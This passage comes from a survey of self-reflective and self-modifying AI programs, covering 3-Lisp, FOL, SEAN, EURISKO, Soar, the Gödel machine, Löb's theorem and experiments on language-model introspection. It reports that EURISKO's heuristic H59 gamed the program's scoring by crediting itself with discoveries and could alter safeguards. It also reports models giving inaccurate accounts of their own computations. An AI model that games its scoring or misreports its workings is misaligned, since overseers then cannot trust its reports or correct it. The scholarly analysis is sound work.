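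To keep the calculation manageable, Russell and Wefald have the program consider one step of reasoning at a time and value it as though no more thinking would follow. This can go wrong when two steps are useful only together. Suppose Rosie should repair the tube only if the spare part is cheap and the rest of the display is fairly new. If learning just one of these facts wouldn't change its decision, Rosie assigns no value to either check and makes neither, even if making both would be worthwhile.

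Estimating the value of deliberation could also lead to an infinite regress. The estimate itself takes time, so the program would seem to need another estimate of whether the first is worthwhile, and so on. The usual reply is that the regress can stop at a fixed rule that takes little computation, which the designer chooses because it works well on average. SEAN's regress of interpreters stops in a similar way, at code that runs without deliberation. This reply is reasonable, but the program is then no longer guaranteed to make the best decision in every case, and its performance depends heavily on how well the rule suits the environment.

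### Agents that choose when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge's rule needs only one division and one comparison. Their Tileworld has no tiles, and the agent scores by reaching holes. The agent keeps going if

distance to the chosen hole < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

and deliberates otherwise. Suppose the chosen hole is 5 squares away and the average distance is 12. With an estimated two new holes since the last deliberation, the agent keeps going, because 5 is less than 6. With three, it deliberates, because 5 is more than 4.

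Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold agent, which never replanned until it had finished its plan, and a cautious agent, which replanned before every action. The rate of change ranged from 1 to 80, and making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They repeated each 15,000-step simulation 25 times. Effectiveness was the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved.

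When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in worlds that changed slowly, and worse once the rate of change passed about 28. The adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate. As planning took longer, the cautious agent lost the most effectiveness. When planning took 4 steps, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

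The cautious agent's success in fast worlds is compatible with Pollack's results, because the two studies measured rates of change on different scales and reasoning always took time in Pollack's experiment. Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent was also unusually stubborn, since it seems to have kept walking toward holes that had already disappeared. It might have done better in fast worlds if it had at least dropped intentions that no longer had a purpose, as SEAN would.

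More surprisingly, the bold agent won in slow worlds when planning took no time. An agent that can think more often without losing time should do at least as well, provided that it thinks well. These agents didn't always think well, because they chose the nearest hole even when another was better. Applying an imperfect rule more often may make an agent change its mind more often without choosing better.

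The adaptive agent's rule also has no term for how long planning takes, although the formula for *V*(*d*) subtracts a penalty for time. This may be why the agent became *less* committed as planning became slower. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so replanning sooner becomes attractive. Those changes are a reason to distrust an old plan, but a slower planner also needs more time to make each new one. The missing term may partly explain why the adaptive agent lost its lead in effectiveness over the bold agent when planning was slow.

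The rule also requires the agent to know how quickly holes appear. Schut and Wooldridge gave their agent this rate and kept it fixed within each simulation. They planned to have later agents learn it themselves.

An agent with several goals must also decide how to divide its time between its intentions. In *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL*, Leask and Logan compare three common methods. An agent that completes one intention before starting another avoids conflicts between them, but may respond too late to an urgent request. An agent that switches between intentions, taking a step of either one or all of them in each cycle, can respond sooner, but the steps may interfere with one another. For example, a robot might open the fridge for one task and then drive away to begin another.

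Leask and Logan conclude that no method is best everywhere, so their programming language, meta-APL, lets the programmer write the method as rules in the same language as the rest of the agent. These rules can inspect and change the agent's current plans. The language also records what each plan is for and deletes a plan when an item it depends on disappears. As in SEAN, the agent can therefore drop a pointless plan without first deciding whether to reconsider it.

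### Language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents face the same choice. A common method, ReAct, prompts the model to reason in words before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri et al., 2025) found that planning before every action uses a lot of computation and makes agents perform worse on long tasks, but that never planning also limits their performance.

One study trained models to decide for themselves when to plan, first on varied artificial examples and then with reinforcement learning on long tasks. In Crafter, a simplified survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, these agents learned from less experience and achieved complex objectives more consistently. They did better still when they followed plans written by people.

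Crafter waits for the agent to move, so the world doesn't change while the agent is thinking. Constant planning must therefore do harm for a different reason than the one Bratman and colleagues worried about. Most likely, the agent keeps replacing plans that were good enough and doesn't finish any of them. If so, faster models will still need to commit to plans, although better planning might reduce that need.

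The Utah agent from 2026 replans only after a step fails. This takes little computation and catches many failures, but the agent doesn't reconsider when a step succeeds and a much better option has appeared. In Rosie's place, it would replace the tube without trying to adjust the contrast.

An agent trained by Paglieri and colleagues' method could in principle learn to notice such options. However, it stores what it learns about when to plan in its network's weights, not in a policy that it can read. It can't look up why it stopped to plan at one moment and not another, or defeat the reason if it was a bad one, both of which SEAN was designed to do.

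## Does the program's description of itself match what it really does?

SEAN bases every change to itself on ME, the theory in which it describes itself. Suppose it has a policy of deleting any procedure it hasn't used for a year. One of its backup routines runs every night, but as a primitive that leaves no record. ME therefore shows no recorded use of the routine, and the policy gives SEAN a reason to delete something it depends on. The policy is sensible and the deliberation may be faultless, but ME's description of the routine is wrong.

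To avoid such mistakes, a program needs a *causal connection* to its self-description, meaning that a change to either one changes the other. In *Computational reflection*, Maes illustrates this with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective program is connected to its self-description in the same way.

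Many self-descriptions are linked to the program in only one direction. A log file follows what a program does, but editing the log does not change the program. A manual has no link in either direction. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, compares a program with an unconnected account of itself to a drunk who talks about the evils of drink without realizing that the story applies to him. He also describes a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs to know what they were doing at that moment, which a general description of themselves wouldn't tell them. They also need somewhere to stand while they think, and the ability to paddle differently afterwards.

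Debugging tools in the early 1980s already let programmers read and alter the records from which the machine runs a program. The information was therefore always accurate, and changing the records changed the program. But these tools depended on the details of each machine, and a debugger had to work carefully around its own records to avoid disrupting itself. Smith wanted a programming language that would give every program this kind of access.

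### 3-Lisp

The language was 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp that Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, designed for his MIT doctorate. A Lisp interpreter works through a program one expression at a time. Its state at any moment has three parts:

- the expression it is working on;
- the *environment*, which lists the variables and their current values;
- the *continuation*, which is whatever remains to be done with the result.

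In (+ 11 (three)), for example, when the interpreter reaches (three), the continuation is "add this to 11 and carry on".

Unlike an ordinary procedure, a *reflective procedure* in 3-Lisp receives the environment and the continuation as data, along with its own arguments as the programmer wrote them. It runs in place of the interpreter's usual next step. In one of Smith's examples, the procedure THREE ignores the environment and passes the number 3 to the continuation, so the expression above gives 14. Another procedure, QUIT, ignores both and returns a message. If QUIT replaced THREE, the addition would never happen, because QUIT would pass no result to the continuation.

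Maes gives an example in which a program reads and changes its own state. The program sets *x* to 36 and then divides *x* by the result of a reflective procedure applied to *y*, which has no value yet.

1. The interpreter reaches the procedure and recognizes that it is reflective.
2. It gives the procedure the symbol *y*, an environment in which *x* is 36, and the continuation "divide 36 by this".
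3. The procedure looks for *y* in the environment and finds no value, so it sets *y* to 1 and passes 1 to the continuation.
4. The program resumes and gives 36.

If the program had already set *y* to 12, the procedure would have passed on 12, and the result would have been 3. An ordinary procedure couldn't handle an unset *y*, because the interpreter would look up the value of *y* first and stop with an error.

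Lisp programmers had long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp. These *meta-circular* interpreters describe the language accurately, but they have no causal connection to the system that runs them. A meta-circular interpreter can't look up a value that the real interpreter has given a variable, and it keeps going when a program running on it quits. 3-Lisp's interpreter looks much the same, but one crucial line calls a reflective procedure directly instead of interpreting it.

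### An endless tower on a finite machine

A reflective procedure is a 3-Lisp program, so it also needs an interpreter. That interpreter is another 3-Lisp program, which needs its own, and so on without end. 3-Lisp allows a program to reach any of these levels, so the language has to behave as if infinitely many of them existed. SEAN stops a similar regress with MICRO-TORPID, a fixed piece of code that it can't deliberate about.

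Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explains how a finite machine can do this. The user's program is level 0, the interpreter running it is level 1, the interpreter running that one is level 2, and so on. Above some level, each interpreter runs only the standard interpreter's code. Des Rivières calls these levels boring. A program's *degree of introspection*, *D*, is the smallest number such that every level above it is boring. An ordinary program has *D* = 1. A program with a simple reflective procedure has *D* = 2, because some of the user's code runs at level 1.

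Suppose a machine can run only programs with *D* = 1, which is roughly what a conventional Lisp system does. If one copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter runs between the machine and the user's program, the machine can handle *D* = 2. With *n* − 1 copies, it can handle *D* = *n*. Since nobody knows *D* in advance, the machine starts with no copies. Whenever it meets something it can't handle, it starts again with one more copy, replaying any earlier input instead of asking for it again. This works for every program with a finite *D*. A program that reflects on its own reflection forever will never finish, just like a program that calls itself forever.

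This is slow because each extra interpreter typically slows a program by a factor of ten or more. At a factor of ten, a program with *D* = 4 would take a thousand times as long. Des Rivières proposes that the machine work out what state the next interpreter up would have been in if it had been running all along. The machine can then move up when it needs to, without starting again, and move back down once the upper level is boring.

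Moving down is risky in general because the user's code may have left a "time bomb" at the upper level, a change that should take effect later and that the machine must not lose. In their joint draft of *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, des Rivières and Smith give a related reason why one can't simply translate the 3-Lisp interpreter into another language. Control can pass from the interpreter into the user's code, so the interpreter is never a closed program.

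3-Lisp makes the problem manageable because its interpreter can run a copy of itself without accumulating any state. Smith says about 50 lines of code are enough to simulate the tower. *3-lisp* describes how a programmer retyped some 2,000 lines of the original system from Smith's thesis and got them running on modern computers after a few changes, which confirms that the method works in practice. The system creates an upper level only when a reflective procedure calls for one.

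### What 3-Lisp's self-description leaves out

A 3-Lisp program's description of its environment and continuation can't go out of date, since the program runs from that same description. But this is true only of what the description includes. Des Rivières lists things that 3-Lisp doesn't expose, including error handling, input and output, and the recovery of unused memory. Smith regards these omissions as a design choice, and notes that if an interpreter hid the continuation, reflective procedures couldn't change the order of the program's steps. But Maes points out that some omissions are unavoidable, because no representation is complete and a system can change only so much of itself and still run.

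The description also leaves out why the program works as it does. Smith had a working version of 3-Lisp within a few weeks, then spent most of a year putting the principles behind it into words. Those principles had guided the design but weren't written anywhere in the code, so a program could inspect every step of its own interpreter and find nothing about what the steps were for. SEAN's recorded reasons were meant to supply some of that missing explanation.

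The same link that keeps a program's self-description accurate can make its code a less accurate description for the people who read it. Maes warns that when a program can change its own interpreter, people can no longer tell what it will do by reading its code, because the program or the interpreter may have changed by then. If the program also repairs its own errors, its programmers may never learn about them.

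### FOL: a theory about a theory

Richard Weyhrauch's program FOL describes itself in statements of logic instead of the working data of an interpreter. In *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (1978), Weyhrauch wants people to be able to question a machine's advice. He imagines a financial program that has reviewed all the data and recommends selling everything to buy stock in "FOL Incorporated". Most people would want to know what theory of prices the program had used, and why that was better than throwing darts. To answer, the program would have to reason about its own theories.

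A user of FOL first gives it a vocabulary and a set of axioms, then uses it to work out what follows. Weyhrauch's introductory example proves in five lines that if Socrates is a man and all men are mortal, then Socrates is mortal. The user can also attach some of a theory's symbols to LISP code or data, so FOL can calculate a result without proving it. SEAN's links between symbols and procedures come from this idea.

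A *metatheory* is a second theory whose subject is the formulas and proofs of the first. Its symbols can also have attachments, in this case to the formulas FOL is working with. A *reflection principle* connects the two theories by letting FOL use a formula in the first theory, without going through its proof there, if FOL proves in the metatheory that the formula is provable. FOL can acquire new rules of inference this way. For example, it could prove once, in the metatheory, that any argument of the same form as the one about Socrates is valid, and then draw each such conclusion in one step.

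Maes gives a small example of how results pass between such theories. John's theory contains the fact that Socrates is Greek and the rule that Greeks are human. My theory contains the rule that humans are mortal. The metatheory includes the assumption that other people use my rules in addition to their own. Someone then asks whether, in John's theory, Socrates is mortal:

1. John's own facts and rules don't settle it, so the question goes to the metatheory.
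2. The metatheory finds my rule about mortality, and now needs John's theory to prove that Socrates is human.
3. That follows from John's fact and John's rule.
4. The metatheory concludes that "Socrates is mortal" is provable for John, and the reflection principle adds the sentence to John's theory.

But suppose John doesn't accept my rule. The metatheory's description of his beliefs was then false, and the program has just added a sentence that John doesn't believe. If the description were of the program's own beliefs, the result would be stranger. The program would wrongly conclude that it was entitled to some belief, the reflection principle would add the belief, and from then on the program really would hold it. A causal connection can remove a mismatch by changing either side, so a match between the program and its description doesn't show that the description was right to begin with.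 (Whether a program can trust such principles when it rewrites itself is a question for the next section.)

### Having a theory of action and acting on it

Batali (1983), in *Computational Introspection*, discusses 3-Lisp, FOL and SEAN together as attempts at the same thing, since each can manipulate representations of its own program and current situation. They differ in what they describe and in what keeps the description accurate:

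| System | What it describes | What links the description to the program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Lisp | The current expression, environment and continuation | The interpreter runs from the same data. | It has no record of reasons. |
| FOL | Formulas and proofs | Attachments and reflection principles carry results across. | The metatheory's assumptions may be false. |
| SEAN | Attitudes, their reasons, and the plan for its own interpreter | The interpreter acts on what ME lists, and the RMS updates ME. | Primitives and the past are poorly covered. |

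Batali argues that intelligent systems need introspection because without it they can't represent some of the problems they must solve. One example is having too many options, which one of Doyle's rules addresses. Batali also argues that an agent should "both embody and represent" a theory of intelligent action, which would explain how and why certain actions achieve the agent's goals. The agent would embody the theory by having it as its program, and represent it by also having a description of it to reason with.

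A program's description of itself can differ from what it really does. A chess program might control the center of the board because of how someone tuned its numbers. It then follows a principle of strategy without representing it, so it can't evaluate whether the principle suits the current position. A program might also represent the principle that it should consider all the evidence while its code stops at the first three items. Any policy that relied on the stated principle would then lead the program to accept conclusions it should have checked.

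SEAN meets Batali's requirement in part. If it adds a step to MACRO-TORPID, the plan for its own interpreter, its behavior changes. But the plan includes little about why its steps should work, which was half of what Batali asked for. In *A Proposal for Research With the Goal of Formulating A Computational Theory*, Batali (1985) planned an agent that would consult an explicit theory of rationality when choosing its actions, even when deciding how to apply the theory. Such an agent would still need some way to apply the theory without consulting it first, or it would never act.

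### What SEAN can't know about itself

Doyle concedes that SEAN's self-knowledge has several gaps. The first is that SEAN doesn't represent the steps inside its primitives. It can record that it ran one, and perhaps the result, but not what happened in between. MICRO-TORPID's steps aren't represented either, so the gap includes some of SEAN's own choices about what to do next. Making each primitive write a log would reduce the gap but not close it, because the code that writes the log would run unrecorded.

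Another gap concerns the past. SEAN's justifications have no dates, so they show what supports a belief now but not when the program acquired that support. The example of six nodes from the section on recorded reasons shows how much this leaves open. With all eight justifications in place, every node is in except node 2. Suppose SEAN has these justifications but doesn't know which one came last:

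| If the last justification was | Nodes that were in before it |
|---|---|
| J7, which makes node 3 a premise | 2, 4 and 5 |
| J5, which makes node 5 a premise | 1, 3 and 4 |

SEAN's records fit both of these very different states of mind, so a policy of distrusting any belief that the program has reversed several times would have no reliable records to use.

Dating each justification, as active logic dates its beliefs about beliefs, would settle this case but not every case. When a loop has two solutions, like "to be" and "not to be", even a complete, dated list of justifications wouldn't show which one the RMS had picked, so SEAN would have to record the choice as well. SEAN could instead save a copy of its whole state of mind after every change, but it already needs a lot of memory, and this would require much more.

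The last gap is between having a desire and believing that one has it. A person can be wrong about what they want, and may find this out when they get it. SEAN, however, acts on any desire listed in ME. Suppose it notices that it has been watching the weather forecast closely and wrongly infers that it must want rain. Once it adds that belief to ME, it may begin forming intentions to bring rain about. The mistaken belief would then have become true, as could also happen with the reflection principle.

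ME can also omit a desire that SEAN seems to have. If the designer wrote every primitive to use as little power as possible, SEAN would behave in many ways as though it wanted to save power. ME would contain no statement about this, so no policy about desires could ever lead SEAN to reconsider it. SEAN therefore knows its desires perfectly only if "desire" just means an entry in ME.

### What language models report about themselves

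Language models have no built-in link of any of these kinds. A model generates statements about itself the same way it generates other text, and nothing in its design ensures that those statements depend on the processes they describe. The relevant information may still be present inside the network, and the model may have learned to use it during training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether its reports are accurate.

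A program's description of itself can be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That is how textbooks explain addition, and the model had presumably learned to give this explanation separately from learning to add.

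Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can ever detect something inside themselves that they couldn't have learned from text. The method, called concept injection, has three steps:

1. Record the network's internal activity while the model reads about some concept, and subtract its average activity for other concepts. The difference serves as a pattern for that concept.
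2. Add the pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the most favorable strength and position in the network. In 100 runs without an injection, it never reported one. It usually failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones made its answers incoherent.

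In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model was checking its earlier activity and not just rereading the text. It also shows that someone who can alter that activity can give the model a false belief about its own intentions.

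Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no sign of self-knowledge in a different kind of test, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 openly available models questions about grammar and word prediction, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences or words. If a model's answers drew on its own workings, they should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they did not. The two results are compatible, because Lindsey tested larger models on a different task, and even those models usually failed at detection.

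Lindsey tested models from 2025, and the most capable ones did best, so later models may do better. Suppose a model detects 20% of injected concepts, there is an even chance that someone has injected one, and false alarms occur in 3% of runs, about the highest rate that is plausible after 100 clean runs. If the model reports an injection, the probability that there was one rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or about 87%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls only to about 45%. It would therefore be reasonable to investigate whenever the model reports something odd, but skipping the investigation whenever it reports nothing would miss four injections out of five.

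## Can a program safely rewrite its own procedures?

If a program rewrites a procedure because of a false report about itself, it repeats the mistake every time the procedure runs, instead of making it once. If the program uses that procedure to make other changes, those changes may be faulty too. Some designers have let the program make a change and repair it after a failure. Others have required a proof in advance that the change is sound, and recent systems test each change on a set of tasks.

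### Repair after failure

In the early 1970s Gerald Sussman, later Doyle's thesis supervisor, wrote a program called HACKER that learned by fixing its own mistakes. Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* presents it as a model of how one learns to solve problems efficiently. HACKER moved simulated blocks with a simulated arm. For each new problem, it looked for an existing procedure and, if it found none, built one by generalizing old code or combining simpler procedures. If the procedure failed, HACKER reconstructed what had happened, identified the type of bug, and searched a library for a patch. It repeated this until the procedure worked or it got stuck.

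Suppose a one-armed robot has to carry a box into the next room. To walk through the doorway with the box, it must be holding the box and the door must be open. Its procedure has three steps:

1. Pick up the box.
2. Open the door.
3. Walk through with the box.

The robot needs its hand to open the door, so it puts the box down during step 2. Step 3 then fails, because the robot isn't holding the box. HACKER's method of diagnosis would go roughly as follows:

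- Would holding the box now conflict with a current goal? No.
- Was the robot holding the box earlier? Yes. If it never had been, the procedure would probably lack a step.
- Did the robot lose the box while achieving another prerequisite of the same action? Yes, while opening the door.

Sussman's name for this type of bug was "prerequisite clobbers brother". The patch is to swap steps 1 and 2.

Doyle recast HACKER as three plans for SEAN. DEVELOP finds or builds a procedure, CRITICIZE applies policies that recognize known bugs, and DEBUG tests the result and repairs any new bugs. The program then deliberates about whether to store each new bug as a policy for checking future procedures. A finger slipping while dialing isn't worth remembering, but doing steps in the wrong order probably is. Doyle knew of no work on how to decide which bugs are worth remembering.

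Five policies on skills prompt the program to use these plans. It should build a procedure it will need, fix one that fails in normal conditions, extend one that fails in unusual conditions, remove harmful side effects, and turn a lucky side effect into a separate procedure. A procedure can need repair even if nobody has altered it. Someone who moved to the Moon, for example, would have to relearn how to walk.

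Doyle argued that HACKER had to search through the control stack for information that SEAN would already have recorded, such as which intention each step served. SEAN does record the robot's reason for picking up the box, but its records have no dates, so they don't show what was true at each moment of a failed run. DEBUG therefore simulates the procedure instead of running it, using the descriptions of the steps to model the situation before and after each one. This also prevents a faulty procedure from doing damage during the test. However, the simulation reveals only bugs that follow from the descriptions. If the description of opening a door doesn't mention that it requires a free hand, the simulation won't reveal the bug in the robot's original procedure.

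CRITICIZE starts again after every change, so two conflicting policies could keep it running forever. Suppose one policy is to open a door before picking up a box, but some doors close by themselves after a few seconds, and the program has learned from another failure to pick up the box first. CRITICIZE would then swap the two steps back and forth. The program needs a further policy to choose between the two, or a rule for giving up.

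Once a procedure works, DEVELOP compiles it into a faster version that replaces deliberations with simple tests of their usual outcomes. The compiled version reflects the program's policies at the time, so it will keep following a policy that the program later abandons. SEAN could guard against this by listing those policies among its reasons for using the compiled version, so that it would stop using that version if it abandoned any of them.

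### Heuristics that modify heuristics

HACKER's designer supplied its methods for analyzing bugs. *EURISKO* (Douglas Lenat, 1983) described a program that could also change the rules it used to make changes. These rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try generalizing it". EURISKO stored each heuristic as a concept with many labelled parts, called slots, so a heuristic could operate on other heuristics just as it operated on ideas in mathematics or circuit design.

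EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, and nobody connected with the program had played the game before the 1981 tournament. Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Lenat reviewed the program's work after about every 12 hours of computing, deleted heuristics that looked wrong, and rewarded ones that looked good. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%.

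Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval design. Under one rule, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

EURISKO also found loopholes in its own scoring. One early heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat's group found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

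Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. EURISKO happened to eliminate this heuristic as one of the first, which solved the problem.

EURISKO could learn from some bad changes. It once replaced "and" with "or" in the quick test for whether a heuristic called H12 might be relevant. The new version of H12 passed the test more often but was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then created several heuristics that would have prevented the change, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a condition. It gave each only some chance of being followed, recorded how they did, and kept one of them and a variant of another.

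Lenat represented EURISKO's control loop, its central procedure, as concepts so that the program could improve it, but every attempt resulted in a bug. He thought this was because the program had too little knowledge of programming or learning. This counts against Doyle's view that an intelligent machine should be able to change any of its procedures, at least for a program with as little knowledge of them as EURISKO had. Representing the loop was still worthwhile, because EURISKO could inspect it to explain what it was doing and to detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop, neither of which required changing it.

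To explain why the successful changes had worked, Lenat started with AM, his earlier program for discovering mathematical concepts. AM made small changes to short pieces of LISP code. For example, two lines of code can test whether something is a set of sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in that code gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes often gave good results because LISP is closely related to mathematics.

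Heuristics written in LISP were much longer, some over a page, and the same kinds of change almost always ruined them. Lenat therefore divided them among more and more slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, conclude that representation is crucial and ask where the meaning of such discoveries lies. Part of it seems to lie in the notation, much of which Lenat had designed himself.

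A self-modifying program also has to be able to build on its own results, or it can stop improving without having made a bad change. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examines how AM arrived at numbers. A heuristic called CANONIZE replaced every element of a list with the same mark, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named these lists of marks "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication. But CANONIZE worked only with a fixed repertoire of ways to group lists and couldn't group the simple objects it had just produced, so it was never useful again.

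### Correct rules that slow a program down

A correct change can still harm a program by slowing it down. Soar, a general problem-solving system from the 1980s, learns by storing the result of each piece of problem solving as a new rule, called a chunk, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. But Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) showed in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* that some chunks take a lot of computation to match against what the system currently knows.

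Suppose Soar has to cross a grid in which each point is connected to four others. With good advice about which way to turn, it finds a ten-step path in ten steps. The chunk it learns is roughly a rule that one can get from the start to the goal if the start is connected to some point, that point to another, and so on. The chunk leaves out the advice, so Soar may have to consider up to 4<sup>10</sup> combinations, more than a million, to apply the chunk.

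The original solution was fast because of knowledge that played no part in showing the answer was correct. SEAN would also risk leaving out such knowledge if it built new procedures from its justifications alone, because a justification lists what a conclusion depends on, not what made it quick to find.

In 1988 Steven Minton called the general difficulty the utility problem, and proposed keeping a rule only if

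average saving × frequency of use > average cost of matching

Suppose a rule saves two seconds when it applies, but applies to only one decision in a hundred, so it saves an average of 0.02 seconds per decision. If checking whether it applies takes 0.03 seconds per decision, the program is better off without it. A program that learns many rules has to make this comparison itself. Dispatcher-Soar, a later system, learned 10,112 rules on top of its initial 1,819.

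Measuring learned rules and deleting the slow ones doesn't guarantee beforehand that a new rule won't slow the program down. According to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a rule learned by the usual methods can take more computation to use than solving the problem again with the original rules. Tambe and colleagues addressed this problem by restricting the language in which Soar states its knowledge. For example, if each point has one northern neighbor, one eastern neighbor and so on, instead of four unlabelled connections, Soar can check a ten-step path in ten steps. But each learned rule, called a chunk, then covers only paths with the same sequence of turns, so Soar needs more chunks to cover the same set of paths.

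### Proving a change correct before making it

One bad rule can make every later result of a theorem-proving program worthless. In 1979 Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz described how such a program could add new rules safely. Before adopting a rule, the program must use its existing rules to prove that anything provable with the new rule is also provable without it. The new rule can shorten proofs, but it can't introduce a false theorem unless the program could already prove one.

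Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore built a working version of a similar idea, which they published in 1981. A user of their prover could write a new simplification procedure as an ordinary LISP function. One example cancels terms that appear on both sides of an equation, turning

*a* + (*b* + *c*) = *b* + *d*

into *a* + *c* = *d*. Before using the function, the prover had to prove that for every expression *x* and every assignment *v* of values to its variables,

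value(cancel(*x*), *v*) = value(*x*, *v*)

Cancelling never changes whether an equation is true. After proving this once, the prover could run the cancelling function directly, without justifying each cancellation.

Proving a change correct before adopting it is far safer than trying it and repairing it later, but the proof guarantees only the properties stated in the theorem. A correct procedure may still be as slow as some of the chunks Soar learns. A proof also requires an exact statement of what the procedure should do, which is easy to write for cancelling terms and much harder for choosing whom to telephone about a meeting.

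### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying proof to an entire program. His Gödel machine has a part that works on its tasks and a part that searches for proofs, and it may rewrite either of them. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a measure *U* of expected future reward. It adopts a new version of its code only after proving that

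*U*(switch to the new code now) > *U*(keep the present code)

A machine that keeps its present code also keeps searching, and might later find something better. Suppose the new code would earn an expected 120 units of reward. The machine should switch if it expects to earn 115 by searching further, but wait if it expects 130, even though the new code is better than what it has.

A Gödel machine's state changes while it searches for a proof, so the theorem has to describe the state at the moment of the switch rather than when the search began. Doyle assumed that deliberation usually leaves the relevant properties unchanged, but a Gödel machine would have to prove it.

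The program can also change the part of itself that searches for proofs, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes. Each switch is the best choice according to the program's axioms and its measure of reward, but the program will miss any improvement that it can't prove to be one. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) summarizes Schmidhuber's result by saying that such a program will find a globally optimal solution, which is true only in this limited sense. If the axioms are wrong about the environment, the program may prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

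The proofs are also very hard to find outside mathematics. Whether a new code-search tool helps a program that writes software depends on how the program uses it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may hinder a program that works with another. Proving that such a change is beneficial would require a theory of the whole situation, which nobody has.

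### Löb's theorem

Even a program with perfect axioms and unlimited time has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Let *T* be the program's axioms, including basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "φ has a proof from *T*". To trust its own proofs in general, the program would have to prove □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, φ is true") for every sentence φ. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that it can't do so without disaster:

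If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

So if *T* proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Like the earlier puzzles about belief, the proof uses a self-referential sentence. Let S be equivalent to "if S has a proof, then φ", or □S → φ.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then □S → φ has one too, because it is equivalent to S.
2. If S has a proof, *T* can also prove that it has one, by checking it. So □S has a proof.
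3. From these two proofs one can construct a proof of φ. Therefore □S → □φ.
4. By assumption, *T* proves □φ → φ. Together with step 3, this gives □S → φ.
5. But that is just S, so steps 1 to 4 amount to a proof of S. *T* can therefore prove □S, and from step 4 it follows that φ.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for a program that builds successors. Suppose a program must never delete a user's files, and takes an action only after proving from *T* that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, it reasons as follows:

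1. If the successor takes some action *b*, it must have found a proof from *T* that *b* is safe.
2. So "*b* is safe" has a proof from *T*.
3. The program now wants to conclude that *b* is in fact safe. For this, it needs to know that if "*b* is safe" has a proof, *b* is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can prove directly that *b* is safe.

The program would therefore have to check every action the successor might take. It can do this for a successor that only sorts a list faster, but not in advance for one that is supposed to find actions the program hasn't thought of, which is the main reason to build a better successor. The program then lacks a proof that the successor is safe, though the argument gives no reason to think it is unsafe. The program would lack the same proof about its own future decisions.

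FOL's reflection rule, which adds a sentence after finding a proof that the sentence is provable, is still subject to this limit. The rule may well be reliable, and FOL can follow it case by case without first proving that it will never lead to a falsehood.

A Gödel machine faces this obstacle when it considers replacing its own proof searcher. It may be able to prove that a particular change is beneficial by working out its consequences. But it can't conclude that every change the new searcher makes will be good just because the searcher will make only changes it has proved to be good.

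### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give the program stronger axioms than its successor. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> consist of *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that everything *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let *T*<sub>2</sub> do the same for *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A program with the axioms *T*<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>99</sub>. But each successor can prove less than the one before, and the hundredth has to use *T*<sub>0</sub>, so it can't approve another successor in this way.

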